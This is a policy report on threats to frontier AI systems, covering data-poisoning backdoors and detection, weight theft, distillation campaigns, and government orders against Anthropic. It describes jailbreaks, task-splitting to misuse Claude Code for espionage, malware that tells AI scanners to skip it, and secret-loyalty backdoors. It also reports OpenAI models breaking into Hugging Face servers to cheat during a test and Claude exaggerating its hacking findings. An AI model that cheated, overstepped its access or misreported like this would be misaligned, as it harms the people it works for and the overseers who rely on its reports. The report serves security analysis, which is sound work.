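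The experiment is therefore more relevant to cameras, phones and drones that carry their own small models. But it also shows how hard it could be for a customer to detect a chip altered in the supply chain. The alteration used only about 1% more of the chip's logic, and most detection methods need the original design or an untouched chip for comparison, and customers usually have neither. Barbaza and colleagues point to an AI-based detector that can recognise this particular hidden channel, but an attacker could switch to one the detector wasn't trained on.

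### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

An outside group that wants to alter a model could start by publishing text on the web and waiting for the developer to collect it for training. Researchers used to assume that the group would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below, and larger models would require more.

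Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a language model. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

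With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect, perhaps because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

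In other experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the total. The researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned some of the examples used in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, so that a trigger made it obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

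This is worrying for companies that collect text from the open web, because an amateur could write 250 documents. But the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to hope that the developer collected them and didn't filter them out. The largest model in the study was also small by the standards of 2026.

The backdoor must then survive the rest of the model's training. When the researchers continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would last through the full process companies use to make a model helpful and safe, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

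### Looking for planted triggers

A company that suspects tampering would like to inspect the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, worked on this problem for several years from 2020 in its TrojAI programme. Competing teams wrote detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two approaches worked best.

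Weight analysis searches a model's weights for unusual statistical patterns without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the investigator has clean and poisoned ones to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to find an input that causes it. It did better as the models grew, but it needs much more computing power.

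In the official tests for a round on language models, the best entries from four teams separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly. The organisers then tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result was little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had hardly reduced the detectors' accuracy. Still, an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, it will almost certainly work at least once.

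Detectors also raise false alarms because ordinary models develop similar weaknesses by accident. If most of the cows in a model's training images are standing on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans". They make sabotage harder to investigate, since finding a trigger does not prove that anybody planted it.

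Investigators can weaken a backdoor once they find it, but they can't be sure that they have removed it without harming the model. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues consider older detection methods hopeless for the largest models, which accept too many possible inputs to search. For a frontier developer, controlling who can change the training data is probably a better use of resources at present than relying on a scan of the finished model.

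### From a trigger to a loyalty

The backdoors in these experiments are simple responses to a trigger phrase. When the phrase appears in a prompt, the model writes gibberish, changes language or stops refusing requests, and somebody has to send the phrase each time. The poisoned documents can teach this easily because they contain examples of the exact behavior.

A secret loyalty is harder to teach because the model has to understand its situation, hide whose side it is on, and stay loyal through months of further training. The 250-document result covers none of these requirements. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data, and the weakening they saw under clean training suggests that even a simple triggered response may not last.

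Reese and colleagues mention an intermediate step, triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The test models with narrow loyalties described at the start go further. Both would also be harder to find, because trigger inversion works by reconstructing the input that sets off a backdoor, and a loyalty that responds to a whole situation may have no single such input. It is therefore too early to dismiss the danger just because today's planted triggers are crude.

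### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Most of the copying experiments work only if the weights can be read somewhere. RAND suggested a device that would let out only a model's answers, and Gekker and colleagues describe how one might work. Their "secure weight module" would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a sealed unit that has no command for releasing them. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among possible security projects. Three of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing, but the conflicts of interest they declare mostly concern testing and auditing rather than this device.

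Confidential computing, part of RAND's level 4, has a similar aim. But it runs on general-purpose processors with dozens of supporting components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to reach the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system and would accept only the few instructions needed to run a model. It would keep the weights in memory that nobody could rewrite, separate from the memory for questions and answers. An independent monitor would watch for forbidden operations, and the module would erase its secrets if somebody tried to open it.

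Companies already protect cryptographic keys with sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would need the power of a full AI processor, and nobody has yet put all the parts together. Leading firms estimate that developing a casing that could resist the best-resourced states would take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years away. They suggest that it should slow the model by less than 10%, but engineers have not yet shown that this is possible.

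The model's answers are even harder to protect. A rival could distil the model by asking it questions, however well the box protected the file. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving customers less information about the model's probabilities and reasoning, adding a little noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. These details matter because the leak in the last-layer experiment came through features that the companies had offered deliberately. But every restriction makes the model somewhat less useful to honest customers, and nobody knows how to set a reliable limit on what the answers reveal.

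Even a perfect module would leave gaps. It would only run finished models, so the copies that researchers train and modify would still need protection elsewhere. It would also run a backdoored model just as it would a clean one. The protections that keep thieves out would make the module difficult for its owner to inspect, which would help a manufacturer hide a circuit like the one in the Wi-Fi experiment.

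Someone must also hold the cryptographic keys that determine which modules are genuine and which weights they will accept. In today's confidential computing, the hardware maker usually holds them, but Gekker and colleagues think the new modules may need a different arrangement. A government or chip maker that held the keys might be able to stop the model from running without having a copy of it.

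## Recorded cases of leaks, copying and unauthorised use

Outside groups have taken a huge number of answers from AI companies' models, some confidential documents and a few of the less advanced models. No public report has confirmed that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, apart from leaks. The thefts reported since then involve less advanced models.

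### Leaked and stolen weights

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. Its image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks, and the company confirmed the break-in. The stolen models were customised, improved versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download for free.

Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights without a break-in. In February 2023 it offered them to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Anyone who had received a copy could have leaked the files.

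In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model.

LLaMA and Miqu fit the safety report's exception for leaks, since in both cases somebody seems to have passed on files that the developer had shared willingly. NovelAI is harder to classify because its files also became public, but intruders had taken them, as the developer itself said. The report's finding holds for frontier models, but it holds for all model weights only if the NovelAI case counts as a leak rather than a theft.

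Criminals have since started stealing models for extortion. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on several such cases in one quarter of 2026. The attackers took private models, code and prompts from North American and European firms in technology, media and healthcare. One group threatened to publish a healthcare organisation's drug research and a model the organisation had built unless it paid.

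Thieves can also target companies that store other people's models. Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers, and criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026. In the first breach, a well-known criminal group stole billing information and credentials, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. In the second, the attackers reached datasets and other AI-related data by breaking into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the first group gained access to some partly built AI models. This does not prove that the group copied them, and nobody has suggested that any of them was a frontier model.

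These cases mostly support RAND's advice to look for a second, less protected copy. In the LLaMA and Miqu leaks and the Fireworks breaches, someone other than the company that had trained or commissioned the model held the weights. A developer that guards its own servers well can still lose a model through a customer or a hosting company.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented insider case involves secrets about AI infrastructure rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the systems that join them into supercomputers (SecureWorld, *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China*, 2026). He wanted the documents for a start-up in China.

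According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account for about a year from May 2022. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he seemed to be at work. Google found the early uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investors' event in Beijing.

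His lawyers did not deny at trial that he had copied the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) describes their argument that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's rules for employees as crimes. The jury rejected this argument after three hours. On 29 January 2026 it found him guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

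The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, but not that anyone directed him. He looks more like a founder seeking an advantage than an agent following orders, and he does not fit obviously into the analysts' division between insiders, rival firms and foreign states.

On 1 September 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The law allows up to ten years for each count of trade secret theft. A sentence this light will do little to deter an engineer who expects a start-up to make him rich, so companies will have to rely more on catching the copying early. Google had the records it needed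 to catch Ding but looked at them too late.

### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

Distillation accounts for most of the known copying, at least by volume. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 false accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a company that examined each account separately could easily miss the campaign.

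Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By that count, DeepSeek, the best known of the three firms, was responsible for less than 1% of the exchanges.

A teacher model can give a student model answers to imitate, write thousands of practice tasks for it, or grade its attempts so that training rewards the better ones. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for grading. It also says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would give a student model examples of method as well as results. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also requested harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

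Anthropic says it identified the firms with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. Some of the metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek or matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

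This is fairly detailed, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Identifying who sent a request also doesn't establish what the firm did with the answer. Engineers at a Chinese AI company might use Claude to write ordinary software, which would break Anthropic's rules without being distillation. Anthropic would reply that the requests were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, unlike normal use.

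The number of false accounts shows the size of the market for them better than the size of any one firm's campaign. Lawfare describes sellers who forge identity documents for Chinese customers, or travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass identity checks in person. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Anthropic says that one proxy network mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

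### Six firms in a government advisory

OpenAI made similar accusations that February. Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on China, quoted a memo in which the company accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April Michael Kratsios of the White House sent federal agencies a memo in which he accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing proprietary information. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that reportedly involved about 28.8 million queries, more than twice MiniMax's total.

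The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. The agencies named six firms, which they say took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The entry for Z.AI below also draws on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

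| Firm | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in the advisory | What the agencies say the firm wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent functions for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics and training data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
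| Alibaba | About 28.8 million (reported) | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for Qwen |
| StepFun | No figure | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | No figure | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies say the firms buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also describe software that sends each request through whichever route is open, switches automatically when a provider blocks one, and strips out details that could identify the sender. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

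Moonshot allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June, and used it to train Kimi K3. This is the most serious case for anyone who hopes to keep a new model's abilities from rivals by restricting access.

Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the next month, so DeepSeek could not have used either by mid-2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek kept updating V3 for the rest of the year, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong dates.

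The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use. Training on its answers would not break any rules or require a fake account.

Several companies have made the main accusation separately, so these slips do not undermine it. But they are a good reason to distrust the model-by-model lists, which news reports treated as the advisory's great strength. The agencies may also have added less evidence of their own than it seems. Anthropic's February post had already described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts asking for imagined reasoning. If the agencies took these details from Anthropic, the advisory is not independent evidence for them.

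The agencies are more careful about the Chinese government, which they say was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed them. Awareness would also be weak evidence of direction, since American companies had been complaining in public for months. On this evidence, the six belong with rival firms rather than foreign states in the list of outside groups.

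Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies "all over the world" to extract its models' abilities, though the American government has named only Chinese companies.

### China's denial and the charge of a double standard

China rejected the advisory the day after it came out. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Neither the spokesperson nor the embassy addressed specific allegations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none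 of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

A better argument from critics is that the American companies built their own models from other people's work, and so are badly placed to complain when somebody else trains a model on their output. The companies collected enormous amounts of text from the web without asking the people who wrote it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

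EPIC, an American privacy organisation, discussed the double standard when DeepSeek first became famous. It accepted that Chinese companies' theft of intellectual property was a real problem, and that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, might be right that DeepSeek had distilled American models. But it wanted technical evidence, because everyone involved had reasons to present DeepSeek's success as cheating.

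The comparison is a fair criticism of the companies' character, but it does not settle whether distillation harms anyone. Authors sued over lost income and lack of consent. The American government worries mainly that the abilities will reach Chinese military and intelligence services, which Just Security treats as a separate concern from the companies' commercial losses. That worry would be just as reasonable if the companies had paid for all their training data.

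It is also unclear which law the distillers broke. Fortune described Anthropic's complaint as one about corporate law, but the sentence it quoted mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. The research group LawAI doubts that American trade secret law covers mass distillation, because distillers receive the same kind of answers as any paying customer. An American appeals court once let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass copying of online life insurance quotes, but LawAI thinks that case does not extend to distillation.

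LawAI would think differently if distillers had obtained hidden material, such as the full private reasoning that a model produces before it answers, but it sees no evidence of this. The agencies accuse the firms of extracting reasoning, but the two positions are compatible, because a model asked to imagine the reasoning behind an answer writes a new explanation, which may not match the original reasoning.

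Toner (2026), who studies AI policy, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that academics commonly distil major companies' models in their research. A ban on distillation would affect these legitimate researchers as well as companies that distil their own models.

Even the milder measures the agencies recommend, such as having companies secretly give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, could hurt ordinary customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so more than four out of five people getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong. The Next Web and SecureWorld both object that these customers would have no way to find out.

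### How much ability the campaigns transfer

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' work. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, concluded that China could "never get ahead" by distilling American models. Better detection would set Chinese developers back badly if the agencies are right, but would slow them only a little if distillation is just a convenience.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls the number of exchanges "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons they could not predict. Working out which answers help, and how to mix them with other data, is itself a research problem. On this view, the Chinese firms needed considerable skill to benefit from what they took.

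The effect of such exchanges on a model is difficult to judge from the totals, as DeepSeek's case shows. The company used 1.5 million examples to fine-tune V3, according to its technical report. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would make up a tenth of those examples if DeepSeek used them all, but a negligible share of the trillions of tokens in the earlier stage of training. A tenth of the fine-tuning data could matter a great deal if it taught the model to reason, or very little if it only improved the model's style.

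The agencies also criticise the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had disclosed that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. Adding the price of the answers would barely change it. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet's output in 2025, 150,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $2,250. If they were ten times as long, they would cost $22,500. A much larger omission is the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spent developing models good enough to copy.

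Some firms may distil because they have few good alternatives. A researcher told Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that his team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor and unreliable. That would make American models' answers more valuable to a Chinese developer than to an American one, which can buy good data at home.

Epoch AI put the lag between open-weight models and the frontier at four months, but this does not show how much the open-weight models owe to distillation. Distillation would produce a lag of some months because a model can't be distilled until it is available, but developers who had fewer chips and did not distil would also lag. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Only the firms could run it, and they have no reason to publish the result.

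MiniMax's behaviour is perhaps the strongest evidence that distillation helps a lot. The company wouldn't have redirected half its traffic to the new model within a day unless it thought the model's answers were worth having. This doesn't support Bessent's claim that a firm that distils can never get ahead, because a developer can learn from a teacher model and then improve on it by other means.

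### Using a model without permission

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations because it considered the model's ability to find software flaws too dangerous for general release. The group reportedly got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The group did not take the model's weights and seems to have been more curious than malicious. RAND's levels for protecting weights would not have prevented this unauthorised use unless they also covered the contractor's access.

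In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage, trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group did not need to break into Anthropic to do this. Its operators told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

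A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence others would need to confirm the story.

The group could use a frontier model until Anthropic noticed, and it paid little more than the price of some accounts. This kind of access might be enough for a state that wants a model for hacking. Its main weakness is that the developer can read the requests. Anthropic detected the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims, and it could have done none of this if the group had been running a stolen copy.

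Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Most of the people behind these operations wanted to use the AI system as a tool and had no interest in possessing it.

Other attackers avoid the developer's monitoring by running models on hijacked computers. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects an allegedly China-linked group of installing open-weight models in cloud accounts it had broken into, where no AI company could see its questions. If so, the group needed to steal only computing power. This fits the earlier calculation that stealing a model is less worthwhile when a free one is only a few months behind the frontier.

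An attacker can also take over an AI assistant that somebody else is using. SecurityBrief describes malware that hides in the folders used by programmers' AI assistants and plants settings that push the assistant into running the attacker's code. The group behind it also wrote instructions into its malware to make AI security scanners fail or skip the dangerous part. In both cases, as with a backdoor, the owner still has the system and believes it is working normally, but the attacker has not changed the model's weights or training.

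OpenAI has acknowledged that its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, during a security test, to find information that would help them cheat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models reached some internal datasets and credentials. No outside group was directing them, so this was not a capture in the sense used here.

### Cases that never become public

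Most of these accounts come from the companies involved, which decide what to publish and when. In its distillation post, for example, Anthropic presents evidence of copying and also argues for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The company reasons that Chinese firms' progress depends partly on American models, so their success does not show that the restrictions have failed. This may well be true, but the argument gives Anthropic a reason to describe the campaigns as large and important.

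Companies have an incentive to keep quiet when they lose something through their own carelessness. A developer that admits losing its model's weights has to explain the failure to customers, investors and the government, whereas it can present itself as a victim if it accuses a Chinese rival of breaking its rules.

The public record also over-represents attacks that are easy to discover. Extortionists tell victims what they have stolen to get paid. People who leak a model want others to download it. Distillers have to query the model through the developer's own service, which keeps records. A spy who copies a file does none of these things, and a skilled one removes the traces. This bias alone could explain why the public cases include so many criminals and distillers but no state that has stolen a frontier model.

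In February 2026, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the skilled, persistent hacking groups that usually work for states. By September it was warning that hackers with various motives were "increasingly targeting AI assets", including model weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Attackers may have changed their behaviour in those seven months, or Google may have become better at noticing them. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below RAND's security level 3, so neither could be confident of detecting a top-priority state operation.

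The absence of a confirmed theft is some evidence that there have not been many. If, for illustration, each theft of frontier weights had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that five thefts had all stayed secret, and a 12% chance that 20 had. At that rate, the public record is compatible with a handful of secret thefts, but dozens would be rather surprising. If only 1% of thefts became public, even 20 would probably all have stayed secret.

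A longer list of cases would not supply the number missing from the thief's calculation, the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds. Heiding and Inglis have catalogued more than 300 thefts, which should help show what methods thieves use. But if the catalogue contains only successes, it can't show how often those methods work. A list of 300 successes would look the same whether thieves had made 400 attempts (a 75% success rate) or 30,000 (1%).

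## Recorded attempts to take command by order, purchase or force

A government, a buyer or an army can interfere with an AI system without copying anything. In 2025 Elon Musk tried to buy control of OpenAI. In 2026 the US government tried to dictate how the military could use Anthropic's Claude, and later it cut off foreigners' access to the company's two newest models. The people behind these attempts acted in public, so outsiders know much more about what they wanted and what they got than they do about spies.

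### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair software flaws.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute or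 so. The answers stopped at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

The order restricted access to the models, but Anthropic kept the weights, and the government gained no copy and no power to direct what the models did. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because the company couldn't tell the two groups apart quickly enough.

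Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Most of what the public knows about the reason for the directive comes from Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

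Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. In its tests, several weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model tested could also write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If these tests are right, the order did not keep that ability from foreigners.

However, the tests do not show what the next jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The company also expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that worked much more broadly. Given those two statements, an official could reasonably worry about even a small failure in the safeguards. It is harder to defend acting within hours on evidence that, by Anthropic's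 account, the government had described only verbally.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

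Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old safeguards did. Government researchers tested both sets of safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order look somewhat less necessary.

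Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will assign staff to help with the testing, tell the government about serious jailbreaks, and contribute computing power to joint research. Anthropic presents these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, the government demanded. They may matter more than the order did, because they give officials a regular role in every important release.

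Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the firm warns that companies may have to trace every internal tool that could send a request to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee in an American office is using one. The episode is good evidence of what officials are willing to try, but McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, goes too far in claiming it formally confirmed that this doctrine covers models customers use over the internet. Anthropic complied, the government withdrew the order within three weeks, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

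Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and fair rules. Without one, companies may give in to requests that have no published basis. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first.

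### What the Pentagon demanded

The dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about how the military could use a model it already had. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would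 use deadly force without human control.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called these concerns "understandable" when he met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, but said no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label designed mainly for companies that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

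Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

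The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, enforce the limits technically, or change or switch off a model the military had installed. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the agreement without Anthropic knowing. The Pentagon wanted the company to consent, and perhaps also to be sure that the next version of Claude would do what it was told.

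### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its reach depends on what the government asks for:

| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Information about models and their training | The Biden administration used the Act for this in 2023 |
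| First place in the queue for Anthropic's ordinary service | Well established |
| The same model without the contractual restrictions | Disputed, with the wording perhaps favouring the government |
| A retrained model without its built-in safeguards | Much more doubtful |

The dispute over contractual restrictions depends on whether they are part of the product. The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same model on different terms, since the weights are the same. The Act's very broad wording lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government would be ordering a new product. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

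Forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge rejected. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the comparison is only partly reassuring for Anthropic. The company could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, though the courts have not settled that question.

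This distinction matters because a model can refuse a task that no contract forbids. If the Pentagon feared refusals during an operation, changing the contract would not be enough. It would have to ask for retraining, where its legal position is weakest.

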